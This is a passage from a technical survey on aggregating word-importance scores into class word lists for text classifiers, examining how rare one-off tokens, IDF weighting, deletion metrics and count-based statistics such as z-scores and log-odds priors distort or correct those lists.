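Mor and colleagues' own formula treats some anchors as errors. They assume each token in a text comes from either a background distribution p, which supplies ordinary words, or an anchor distribution q, which supplies words that really influence the classifier. A token that is not an anchor comes from p. An anchor comes from q with probability α and from p with probability 1 − α. An anchor that comes from p is a false anchor.

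They then look for the p and q that make the actual texts as probable as possible, which means maximising

Σ [ A⁺ × log(αq + (1 − α)p) + A⁻ × log p ]

over all words. In the solution, p is the word's share of all non-anchors, and the mixture αq + (1 − α)p is its share of all anchors. Solving for q gives the probabilistic score:

q = (1/α) × (A⁺ / all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (A⁻ / all non-anchors)

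Setting α = 0.5 assumes that half of all anchors are false. "The" makes up 2,940 of the 20,000 non-anchors, or 14.7 per cent, so it should make up 7.35 per cent of all anchors through false anchors alone. It makes up only 6 per cent, so its score is negative. "Great" makes up 8 per cent of the anchors, compared with the 0.05 per cent expected from false anchors. "Kumar" gets a small positive score, because one anchor out of 1,000 is very little evidence. A smoothing step then raises the scores to remove negative values without changing their order.

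The result depends on α. At α = 1 no anchor is false, and the formula ranks words by raw anchor count, as the square root does. In the example, "the" overtakes "kumar" when α reaches about 0.6. Mor and colleagues used 0.5 in their experiments. That choice can't be checked against the texts, because the model fits them at least as well with α = 1 as with any lower value.

This method has the advantage of taking its background from the same texts as the anchors. For positive tweets about the coronavirus, the square root ranks "corona" 15th and "co" (presumably left over from Twitter's t.co links) 11th. The probabilistic score drops both to around 750th because they occur so often without being anchors. Weighting words by their rarity in Wikipedia would probably have pushed "corona" up.

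### A deletion score for class lists

Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on four collections of short texts: tweets about the coronavirus, tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and Amazon reviews of toys and of home goods. The classifiers labelled the tweets by sentiment and the reviews as spam or not spam. No text was longer than 200 characters, because longer texts gave fewer anchors and less meaningful results. Results were similar for all three models (logistic regression, BERT and DeBERTa).

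To compare the lists they used AOPC^k, a deletion test for a whole class. (AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve".) It deletes the top word on the list from every text that the classifier puts in the class, then the top two, and so on up to k, which was 20 here. After each step it measures how far the probability of the class has fallen:

AOPC^k = 1/(k + 1) × mean over texts of Σ [ P(class | whole text) − P(class | text without the top i words) ], for i = 1 to k

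The mean runs over all the texts in the class, and a text with none of the listed words adds zero. A rare word therefore has little effect on the mean, even if deleting it changes the probability a lot. Suppose a class has 1,000 texts. "Great" occurs in 100 of them, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.3 each time, so the mean falls by 0.03. "Kumar" occurs in one text, and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.9, so the mean falls by 0.0009. Deleting twenty such names, each from a different text, would lower the mean by 0.018, which is less than deleting "great" alone.

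So AOPC^k keeps one-off tokens from ranking high, but it also ranks rare words low when they carry real evidence. If "unwatchable" occurs in three negative reviews out of 1,000 and decides the prediction in each, deleting it lowers the mean by less than 0.003. Averaging importance scores can have the same effect. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues report in *Summarize with Caution* that many common interpretability tools produce a makeshift overall score for a feature by taking the mean absolute value of its scores across the data. If a word scores zero in every text that lacks it, this mean is the sum of its absolute scores divided by the total number of texts, so it ranks words as the sum would. That ranking can be very different from one based on each word's average over only the texts that contain it.

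Varied wording also lowers the deletion score. In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used AOPC^k for a classifier that separates human customers from chatbots. Scores were lower for the texts it classified as human. They attribute this to people varying their language more, so that the top 20 words overlap less with any single text. A low AOPC^k may therefore reflect varied wording within a class more than the quality of the list. When they made separate lists for different dialogue acts, such as stating a travel need, the scores rose in every setting.

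### Similar scores for different lists

In Mor and colleagues' tests, the average did worse on AOPC^k than the other formulas. The square root, the entropy-weighted formula and the probabilistic score performed similarly, although the probabilistic score's curve was consistently the steepest at the start. By contrast, Van der Linden and colleagues had found that the square root barely beat a random order, while the average and the entropy-weighted formula were clearly better. They tested the formulas on 3,000 review sentences and on newsgroup posts in 20 classes.

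The way each test deletes words probably explains much of this disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed a fixed number of words from every text, choosing the words in it that ranked highest for the whole collection. Every text therefore lost words, even when rare words topped the list. Under the square root, the first words removed were often ones like "the", which the classifier hardly needed. Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 words on the class list, which leaves most texts unchanged if those words are rare. The studies also used different explanation methods and models: van der Linden and colleagues used LIME scores and older networks, while Mor and colleagues used anchors and mostly newer models.

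The lists themselves differ much more than the AOPC^k scores suggest. Mor and colleagues print the top ten words for two classes:

| Formula | Toy reviews, not spam | Home reviews, spam |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful, happy, pleased, good |
| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small | great, love, best, good, and, my, I, perfect, loves, ever |
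| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender, implement, farewell, silky |

The square-root and probabilistic lists share six of their ten words in both classes. The other four words in each square-root list are mostly ones like "the", "was" and "my", which a reader would find useless. But AOPC^k penalizes a useless word only for the place it takes up. It also gives most weight to the top of the list, because the first word's effect counts in all 20 steps and the last word's in only one. Both lists for home reviews start with "great", "love" and "best", so they were likely to score alike.

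Mor and colleagues accept that AOPC^k does not capture the difference, and they argue from the lists that the probabilistic score is more useful. They are probably right, but apart from a test in which they replaced words, their only evidence is their own reading of the lists. Hou and Castanon also relied on their own reading of their word clouds.

### Minimum counts

The simplest remedy for one-off tokens is to drop rare words. Mor and colleagues recomputed the average without words that occurred fewer than five times in the training set. This would make high averages due to pure chance much less common. With one anchor in every 21 tokens, a word that occurs five times has about one chance in four million of being an anchor every time.

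The fix has two gaps, however. First, a word that is an anchor five times out of five still scores 1.00 and ranks above "great", and the five occurrences may not be independent, since they might come from reviews of the same lavender candle. Second, Mor and colleagues counted occurrences in the training set but took the anchors from the test set, so a word with five training occurrences can appear once in the test set and get a perfect average there.

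They also used a threshold of five to speed up the probabilistic score, and reported a considerable speedup with a negligible loss of quality. But they measured quality by AOPC^k, which gives rare words almost no credit, so dropping those words could hardly have lowered it much. We can therefore learn little from this result about whether the dropped words were evidence.

The same problem affects another of their findings. When they required less statistical certainty from Anchors, the computation got faster and AOPC^k usually improved. Errors on a common word tend to cancel out over hundreds of occurrences, so the less certain scores do little harm to the words that AOPC^k measures, but a word that occurs only once has no other occurrences to offset its error.

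Filtering out stopwords makes a list look tidier, but it can also remove the words that the formula ranks highest. Mor and colleagues' list for non-spam toy reviews begins with "not" and "but". With stopwords removed, it begins with "small", "broke" and "disappointed".

### Retraining the classifier a hundred times

A word may also reach the top because of an accident in one training run. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, dealt with this by training the classifier repeatedly. They used 38,760 web texts in eight registers (types of text), including how-to guides, opinion, narrative and song lyrics, and a language model called XLM-R. Each run had four steps:

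1. Shuffle the texts, train on two thirds of them and classify the rest.
2. Score the tokens in the classified texts with Integrated Gradients, and rescale the scores so that each text has the same overall size. A word that the tokeniser splits gets the highest score of its pieces, so a fragment like "ONDON" never appears on its own.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each correctly classified text.
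4. Average each word's scores for each register.

After 100 runs, they kept only words selected in more than 60 per cent of the runs and found in more than five documents.

The remaining words mostly made sense. The list for interactive discussion starts with "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer", and the list for how-to guides starts with "how", "recipe", "recipes" and "tips". On average, 82 of the top 100 words for a register were on no other register's list. The classifiers were only moderately good, with a mean F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 65 per cent overall and 26 per cent for spoken texts. No word passed the filter for spoken texts, so that register has no list.

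The top 15 words for narrative still include odd ones such as "1867", selected in 92 per cent of the runs, and "lollies", selected in 66 per cent. Their average scores, 0.36 and 0.35, are about the same as those of "reuters" and "nba".

A given text lands in the classified third of the collection in about 33 of the 100 runs, so a word found in one text can be selected in at most about 33 runs, and a word found in two texts in at most about 56. The 60 per cent threshold will usually exclude both, even without the document count. But for a word found in six texts, at least one of them will be in the classified third in about 91 runs, so the word passes easily if the classifier reacts strongly to it every time. Retraining changes the classifier and the split, but the collection and its peculiarities stay the same.

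A follow-up, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), shows that without the filter, averaging puts one-off tokens first. For informational description, the ten words with the highest average scores, between 0.79 and 0.93, were "lollies", "verdant", "especially", "endorsing", "forebears", "equations", "gerald", "colin", "indy" and "exaggerating". "Colin" had been selected in three of the 100 runs and each of the others in one. The first word that passed the new threshold of 70 per cent was "abstract", in 45th place with a score of 0.56. To collect 100 stable words for a register, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

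The stricter settings also removed the earlier odd entries from the printed list for narrative. "Lollies" was below 70 per cent in the first study, and a new rule excluded strings without letters, such as "1867". "Zlatan", a footballer's first name, passed with 98 per cent. The name is probably rare in everyday English, but a reader who follows sport would see why it is on the list.

### Coverage as a check on overlap

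The follow-up also added coverage, a measure that guards against a fault in token overlap. Coverage is the average share of a class's keyword list that occurs in a text of that class. The list of 50 one-off misspelt names gets a perfect overlap score, but in a class of 436 reviews its coverage would be only 1/436, or 0.2 per cent. Rönnqvist and colleagues' lists of 100 words had a coverage of about 10 per cent, so an average text contained about ten of the words.

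They compared their method with a linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) and with TF-IDF, which uses word counts alone. Distinctiveness in the table is the share of a class's words that appear on no other class's list. Inside advantage is the difference between coverage in the class's own texts and coverage in other texts, divided by coverage in the class's own texts.

| Method | Distinctiveness | Coverage | Inside advantage |
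|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R with stability filter | 82.6% | 10.1% | 44.3% |
| SVM | 91.4% | 10.5% | 39.9% |
| TF-IDF | 29.9% | 10.4% | 43.9% |

Coverage fell severely when Rönnqvist and colleagues chose settings to maximise either distinctiveness or the inside advantage. Coverage alone would also be a bad guide, because a list of stopwords would score very highly on it. TF-IDF matches the neural method on two of the three measures although it involves no classifier, so a good score on those two is no evidence that a list reflects what a classifier does.

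### All predictions or only the correct ones

Rönnqvist and colleagues used only texts that the classifier got right. Hou and Castanon used all texts with the same predicted class, as did Mor and colleagues. The choice can change a list considerably. Suppose that "hilarious" pushes a classifier towards positive in 20 positive reviews and in 40 sarcastic negative ones that it misclassifies as positive. Including the errors gives the word 60 contributions instead of 20.

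Including the wrong predictions describes the classifier better and needs no labels, whereas leaving them out better describes the class as reflected in the correct predictions. Leaving them out also inflates a measure of intuitiveness, because a classifier's strangest reasons are likely to be among its mistakes. The difference matters most for weak classifiers. Rönnqvist and colleagues report a mean F1 score of 41 per cent for informational persuasion in their first study, so the correct predictions show only part of how the classifiers handled that register. Rönnqvist and colleagues suggest running the same procedure on the false predictions to analyse errors.

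Recent studies have not settled on one recipe:

- *FrenchNews-7* (2026), on sorting French news articles by editorial desk, adds up Integrated Gradients scores over articles whose predicted class matches the true label and shows the top ten tokens for each class. It uses the size of the scores without their direction, so a common token can build up a large total whichever way it pushes.
- *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) averages each word's SHAP values over the utterances in a class and takes the top 20 words. This resembles the formula that puts "kumar" above "great".
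- *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts substance use disorders from health records, uses correct predictions only. It divides a token's average score in the correctly identified cases by its average in the correctly identified non-cases, and requires the token to appear in at least 1 per cent of each group.

A percentage threshold like the one in BiPETE is far stricter than a fixed count. In 12,500 tweets, 1 per cent is 125 tweets, compared with Mor and colleagues' threshold of five occurrences. A 1 per cent threshold would remove nearly every one-off token, but also most of the informative rare words.

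### Several lists for one class

A classifier can predict the same class for different reasons, and a single list of words may hide the less common ones. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore grouped the texts before listing words. They kept the five highest-scoring tokens of each text and used a standard algorithm to cluster the texts by those tokens. A one-off token has little influence on the grouping because no other text shares it.

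They first checked the method on film-review sentences with planted code words. Certain pairs of codes determined the label regardless of the rest of the sentence, and the classifier had learned this. Among the test sentences predicted as one class, the method put all 227 that contained a planted pair into one cluster, which contained no other sentences.

They then took 2,500 IMDB film reviews that a BERT classifier had called negative and divided them into five clusters. The largest, with 71 per cent of the reviews, had "terrible", "horrible", "boring", "recommend" and "dull" as its top words. A cluster with 5 per cent of the reviews had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In this cluster, 98 per cent of the reviews stated a rating, such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the sentiment. The cluster held half of the 245 such reviews in the sample. Clustering by how strongly each word is associated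 with the predicted class in the data did much worse, because "3" occurs in positive reviews too. Among the scoring methods, the size of the gradient worked well and Integrated Gradients did poorly.

The classifier used "3" and "/" as evidence in a good number of reviews, though they would look like junk on a list for the whole class. The rule that kept "1867" off the list for narrative would have removed both tokens.

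## Explanation methods that already favour rare words

The rarity weights and minimum counts described so far are applied after scoring. Rarity can also affect the importance scores themselves, because some classifiers weight words by rarity before training. The simplest case is a linear classifier on TF-IDF features. It turns a text into one number per word, the word's count in the text times its IDF, and usually divides these numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

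### LIME on a TF-IDF classifier

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME returns for such a classifier:

LIME coefficient of a word ≈ 1.36 × its model weight × its TF-IDF value

The IDF is the smoothed form given earlier, counted in the corpus used to build the features.

A classifier that responds to a single word, "touching", with a model weight of 1 shows where 1.36 comes from. For each altered copy of the text, LIME picks at random how many distinct words to delete, then picks the words. The classifier's output is zero for copies without "touching". For copies that keep it, the output is slightly higher than for the original, because the output is divided by the text's length and deleting other words shortens the text.

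"Touching" survives in about half of the copies. On average a third of the words are missing from these, which raises the output by a factor of about 1/√(2/3) = 1.22. "Touching" and any other given word survive together in about a third of the copies. A quarter of the words are missing from these on average, so the factor is about 1/√(3/4) = 1.15. For a long text, the least-squares fit comes to

6 × (1/2 × 1.22 − 1/3 × 1.15) = 1.36

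times the TF-IDF value of "touching" in the original text. Every other word gets a coefficient near zero. LIME's coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate coefficients, so the result extends to a classifier that uses many words.

The derivation assumes that LIME makes many copies, weights them equally and does not limit the number of words in the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the formula still matched LIME's output very well with 5,000 copies and the default weighting, which favours copies close to the original. However, in one of their examples the coefficient of "came" was negative under a narrow weighting and positive under a wider one.

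They also assume that each word contributes only a small share of the text's squared length. That assumption is least safe for rare words in short texts. In a ten-word text, one word with an IDF of 9.5 among nine words with an IDF of 2 would contribute 71 per cent of the squared length.

### Counting rarity twice

Suppose two words have the same model weight, each occurs once in the same text, and the corpus has 10,000 documents. Setting the common word's score to 1 gives:

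| Documents that contain the word | IDF | LIME score | LIME score × IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.52 | 5.6 | 32 |

The rare word already scores 5.6 times as high as the common one. Multiplying the scores by an IDF weight of the same form squares that ratio, to about 32. In a class total over texts of similar length, the common word would then have to appear in 32 texts, not 6, to match a word that appears in only one. Hou and Castanon's Wikipedia weight would have a similar effect on scores from a TF-IDF classifier, but the factor would depend on how often each word occurs in Wikipedia.

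Assuming equal model weights favours the rare word. Training usually penalises large weights, and a word that appears in only one training text has only that text to push its weight up. A real classifier will therefore often give the rare word a smaller weight than a common opinion word, which offsets some of the rare word's advantage.

### Anchors follows a similar rule

Anchors favours rare words in much the same way, although it doesn't fit a linear model. Lopardo and colleagues showed that, for linear TF-IDF classifiers with two classes, it leaves out words with negative model weights and adds the others in order of model weight × IDF until the anchor is precise enough.

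When the software tests an anchor, by default it gives each word outside the anchor a one-half chance of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". The placeholder is not in the classifier's vocabulary, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. A word outside the anchor is present half the time, and putting it in the anchor raises the average output by half the product of its model weight and IDF. With a model weight of 1 and no division by length, the two words in the table would raise the output by 4.76 and 0.85. The rare word does more to keep the prediction positive, so the software adds it to the anchor first. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, put typical IDF values between 1 and 10, so rarity can easily outweigh a difference in model weight.

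The order does not depend on how often a word occurs in the text, whereas LIME's coefficient does. But for a different kind of classifier, repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". The anchor for "Food is very good!" is then both words. If a review contains "very" five times, at least one remains in 31 out of 32 altered copies. "Good" alone then has a precision of 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95, so "very" drops out of the anchor even though the classifier requires it. With four occurrences, the precision would be 0.94 and "very" would stay.

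The result for linear classifiers covers only a version of Anchors that checks every possible anchor and takes the most precise of the shortest ones that pass. The actual software searches approximately and doesn't compare the shortest anchors for precision. When the classifier is confident, many short anchors pass and the software picks one more or less at random.

Lopardo and colleagues measured how well the rule predicts which words the software selects. They compared each anchor with the same number of words ranked highest by model weight × IDF. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For neural networks, they replaced the model weight with the gradient.

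| Classifier and texts | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all positive texts | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression, confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive texts | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The rule works well for uncertain predictions and much less well overall. The comparison also doesn't include a ranking by model weight alone, so it can't show how much of the match is due to IDF. The networks took TF-IDF features as input, so the result doesn't apply to a model like BERT.

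A third method, FRED, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the model's output by a given amount. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) proved that, on linear TF-IDF models, FRED also selects words in order of model weight × IDF.

### Why these scores are still faithful

The agreement between the three methods suggests that the preference for rare words comes from the classifier. In the two-word example, the rare word contributes 5.6 times as much to the output, so an explanation that scored the words equally would be inaccurate. Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed a classifier that checks only whether one given word is present. LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0, however rare the given word is.

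A second IDF weight has no such justification, because nothing in the classifier corresponds to it. Readers may prefer the resulting list, but it describes the classifier less accurately.

Readers cannot tell from a single score whether a word ranks high because the classifier learned a large weight for it or because the word is rare. For a linear model, this is easy to fix by showing the two factors separately.

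### When predictable words score near zero

Some scoring methods add their own preference for rare words. Deleting a word can leave an unnatural sentence, so Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed input marginalisation, which replaces the word with guesses from the language model BERT. The method averages the classifier's output over these guesses, weighted by their probabilities. The word's importance is the difference between the original output and this average.

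The trouble is that BERT often guesses the original word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." With "air" hidden, BERT gives "air" a probability of 0.9877. Suppose, with invented outputs, that the classifier returns 0.9 with "air" in place and 0.1 with any other word there. The average over the guesses is

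0.9877 × 0.9 + 0.0123 × 0.1 = 0.89

so the output falls by only 0.01, although losing the word would lower it by 0.8. (The actual method compares log-odds, but the score is small on that scale too.) Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's last layer random weights three times, and "hot", "air" and "balloons" scored near zero every time.

They tested the method on BERT classifiers for three datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), e-SNLI (pairs of sentences that may agree or conflict), and MultiRC (questions about a paragraph). They also compared the words it highlights with words that people had marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the method highlights.

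| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's first guess is the original word | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| Recall, BERT replacement | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Recall, plain deletion | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

When BERT's top prediction was right, its average probability was 0.81 to 0.86, which left little for other words. The texts in MultiRC average 299 tokens, compared with 20 to 24 in the other two collections, and a missing word is easier to predict in a longer text. This probably explains much of the very low recall on MultiRC, although annotators there marked whole sentences rather than words. On e-SNLI, where recall counts words that at least two annotators marked, the two methods have almost the same recall, so predictability does not always lower recall this much.

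Words like "of" and "the" are often easy for BERT to guess, though some less common words are too. For example, it gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 before "stone". BERT would almost never guess a misspelt name, so the name keeps nearly its whole score, and a method meant to produce more natural text can end up favouring one-off tokens. Anchors may have a similar problem when a language model fills the gaps, as in Mor and colleagues' study. The model tends to restore a predictable word even when it isn't in the anchor, so adding that word to the anchor gains little.

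Pham and colleagues also found that, on film reviews, the deletion test favoured whichever scoring method removed words the same way the test did. BERT replacement did worse than plain deletion when the test deleted words (an area under the curve of 0.473 against 0.424, where lower is better), but better when the test replaced them with BERT's guesses (0.492 against 0.507).

They then retrained the classifier on texts with the top-scoring words removed, so that it would be used to gaps in the text. Deleting the top 10 per cent of words lowered accuracy from 92.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent when the words were ranked by plain deletion, and to 76.2 per cent when they were ranked by BERT replacement. A bigger fall indicates a better ranking, so plain deletion did slightly better here. In the other settings the difference was not statistically significant.

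### Transformers

BERT, RoBERTa and other transformers have no IDF term. If their importance scores favour rare words, the preference must come from training or from the scoring method, and there is little evidence on how strong it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews research on token frequency in language models, but the studies it lists cover representations, outputs and single neurons, not importance scores.

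The most recent measurement, *TAME* (2026), examined surprise rather than frequency. It scored the tokens in answers used to fine-tune language models, and the scores correlated with how improbable each token was under the original model (ρ = 0.68). But the highest-scoring tokens included ordinary words such as "completely", "fine" and "safe". In a Llama model, medical terms made up 2.9 per cent of the tokens but received only 0.44 per cent of the importance in the top percentile. Medical terms are presumably rarer in general English than "fine", so a preference for surprising tokens need not put rare words at the top. These scores are for training answers, though, and scores for a classifier's input may differ.

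Scoring methods can also favour particular tokens when the text contains no evidence for the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. In one collection, every token was either a full stop or a comma. The classifiers could do no better than chance, but all six scoring methods favoured some tokens or positions more than random noise could explain. On ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients ranked full stops first more often than commas, while the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Kamp and colleagues did not test whether scores were related to corpus frequency. Their design would suit that test, because with random labels any such relationship would have to come from the model or the method.

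Other studies suggest how a frequency effect could arise:

- *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined a term that influences which tokens an attention head takes information from. In one head this term had a correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, and in another −0.31, so the model's weights contain information about rarity even without an IDF term.
- *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that altering a rare word shifts a text's embedding more than altering a common one. A method that removes words might therefore score rare ones higher, but only if the classifier's output responds to the shift.
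- *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compared importance scores by part of speech in three language models. Prepositions and similar words scored lowest, and content words such as nouns had a higher median than function words. Function words are very common, so this fits a frequency effect, but they also carry less meaning.

The closest measurement is in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023), which studied models that turn a sentence into a single embedding. The study scored each word with Integrated Gradients and compared the scores with the word's information gain, which is how much its presence changes the expected mix of words in the sentence. For example, "the" changes this mix very little, while "NLP" changes it a lot. Information gain tends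 to be higher for rarer words.

When the embedding came from BERT's special classification token, information gain explained none of the variation in BERT's scores before further training. It explained about 32 per cent after the model was trained to place similar sentences close together and others far apart. For RoBERTa the share rose from 2 to about 30 per cent. Results were similar when Kurita and colleagues used the negative logarithm of word frequency, which is very close to IDF. But when they averaged BERT's embeddings over all tokens, information gain explained 24 per cent before the extra training and 23 per cent after it, so the effect of that training also depends on how the model combines its tokens.

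It makes sense that a model trained to match sentences would rely on words that reveal the topic. A sentiment classifier has less reason to, because a rare noun may reveal a review's topic but not whether the reviewer liked the film. None of these studies measured how importance scores vary with word frequency in a transformer trained to classify texts, so it is unclear whether Hou and Castanon's weight counts rarity twice for RoBERTa, as it would for a TF-IDF model. They could check this by taking their existing scores, before the weight is applied, and plotting each token's average score per occurrence against its document frequency.

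## Telling a rare token that is evidence from one that is not

Whether a rare token deserves a place on a class word list depends on two questions. Does the classifier rely on the token, and does the token bear on the label? The answers can differ, and all four combinations occur:

| | Bears on the label | Does not bear on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on it | "unwatchable" in a negative film review | "Posting" in a message about atheism |
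| Classifier does not rely on it | "dreadful" in a review that ends "3 out of 10" | "kumar" in a product review |

"Dreadful" is in the table because of a finding in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it stated a numerical rating. "Dreadful" is sound evidence in such a review, but a faithful explanation should give it a low score because the classifier largely ignores it. "Kumar" got onto the list for home-goods reviews through the averaging formula and was most likely an anchor there by accident.

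"Posting", the header word from the LIME experiments, is a common word. To test the newsgroup classifier on other text, LIME's developers collected 819 web pages on each of the two religious topics. The classifier's accuracy was 94.0 per cent on held-out newsgroup messages but 57.3 per cent on the web pages. After they removed many of the misleading features by hand and retrained it, it scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. So the link between "Posting" and atheism was real within the newsgroups but did not help elsewhere. Testing on held-out messages could not reveal this problem because they had the same headers.

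*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a much stricter view of what counts as evidence for a label. It argues that no single word should carry information about the label in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it also appears in negations and sarcasm, and a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. The paper grants that a system built only to classify reviews accurately can make good use of the word. The looser standard seems right for class word lists, since no list of single words could make sense under the strict one.

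### How much a count can support

Without texts from elsewhere, the usual way to judge whether a token bears on the label is to count how its occurrences divide between the classes. With two classes of equal size, a token seen once always looks exclusive to one class. If a token has no connection with the label and occurs in five texts, the chance that all five are positive is 1 in 32. Statistical support is the amount of evidence behind an apparent link like this, and it grows quickly with the count:

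| Texts that contain the token | Chance that all are positive | Expected number among 10,000 unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.01 |

Researchers looking for suspicious words in a dataset have often ranked them by pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of a ratio: the class's share of the word's occurrences, divided by the class's share of all texts. Gardner and colleagues point out that a strict ranking of this kind returns words that appear only once, which is also what happens when someone averages anchors. Earlier researchers got round it with arbitrary minimum counts. Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic instead:

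z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the token occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall in the class, and p₀ is the share to expect if the token had no connection with the label. The denominator shrinks as n grows, so a given share counts for more when more occurrences support it. With two balanced classes, p₀ is 0.5, and some invented tokens come out as follows:

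| Occurrences | Share in the class | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 80% | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 6.0 |

Anyone who tests thousands of words at once will get false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. They tested 28,000 words from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. With an overall error rate of 1 per cent, a word then needs a z of about 5. In a two-class task with a vocabulary of that size, a word found in only one class would need 25 occurrences to pass. (The formula uses an approximation that holds for large n, and an exact calculation gives 22.)

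*CKBP v2* (2023) applies the same test to a dataset of commonsense knowledge, leaves out words seen fewer than 20 times, and flags 83 of 3,852 words. The stated reason for the cutoff is that rarer words can't be significant. That is about right if the labels are evenly split, but if a label covers a quarter of the data, a word seen only ten times can be significant.

The z-statistic works well for filtering out one-off tokens but poorly for ranking a class's words. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral class are "for" and "to", which are very common but only slightly associated with it. "Posting" would also pass the test easily. It appears in 22 per cent of messages, so 220 of 1,000 evenly split training messages would contain it, and with 99 per cent of those in one class, its z would be 14.5.

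A word can have a low z and still be connected with the label. If "unwatchable" occurs in three reviews, all negative, its z is 1.7, the same as for a name that occurs in three negative reviews by chance. No statistic based on these counts can distinguish the two words. That requires information from outside the collection, either from a much larger set of reviews or from someone who knows what "unwatchable" means.

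Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, which makes little difference in short sentence pairs. In a long film review that repeats an actor's name five times, this would count one piece of evidence five times, so it is safer to count the texts that contain the word.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, dealt with a similar problem in speeches from the US Senate, where they wanted the words that distinguish one group of speakers from another. The measure that later researchers took from them compares the odds of a word in two classes, after adding some imaginary occurrences to each:

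δ = ln[(a + α) / (A + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (B + α₀ − b − α)]

The word occurs a times in one class and b times in the other, and the classes contain A and B words in total. The prior, α, is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and α₀ is the sum of the priors over the vocabulary. Dividing δ by its standard deviation, roughly √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)), gives a z-score.

A flat prior gives every word the same small α. An informative prior sets α according to how often the word occurs in a background corpus, as in *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) and *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how automated vehicles explain their actions. Suppose each class has 100,000 words, the vocabulary has 10,000, and the flat α is 0.01. For the informative prior, let α be the word's count in both classes together:

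| Token | Positive count | Negative count | δ, flat prior | z, flat prior | δ, informative prior | z, informative prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| misspelt name | 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "touching" | 30 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| "the" | 5,100 | 4,900 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

With the flat prior, the misspelt name has by far the highest δ. The informative prior cuts it from 4.6 to 0.7, because it adds one imaginary occurrence on each side, which dilutes the single real one. That is still higher than the δ for "touching", so in this example the prior alone is not enough to rank "touching" above the name. Dividing δ by its standard deviation ranks "touching" first and the name last under either prior, although this also places "the" above the name.

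*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks the word by the lower score, so a word has to be distinctive in both to rank high. This method would rank "Posting" low, because its z-score would be close to zero in any second collection without message headers.

All of these statistics describe the texts and their labels. Even if calculated from the predicted classes instead, they would not show that the classifier relies on a word. "Popcorn" might occur mostly in reviews predicted as positive only because people who mention popcorn also write "fun". To test reliance, an experimenter has to change the classifier's input.

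### Changing the text

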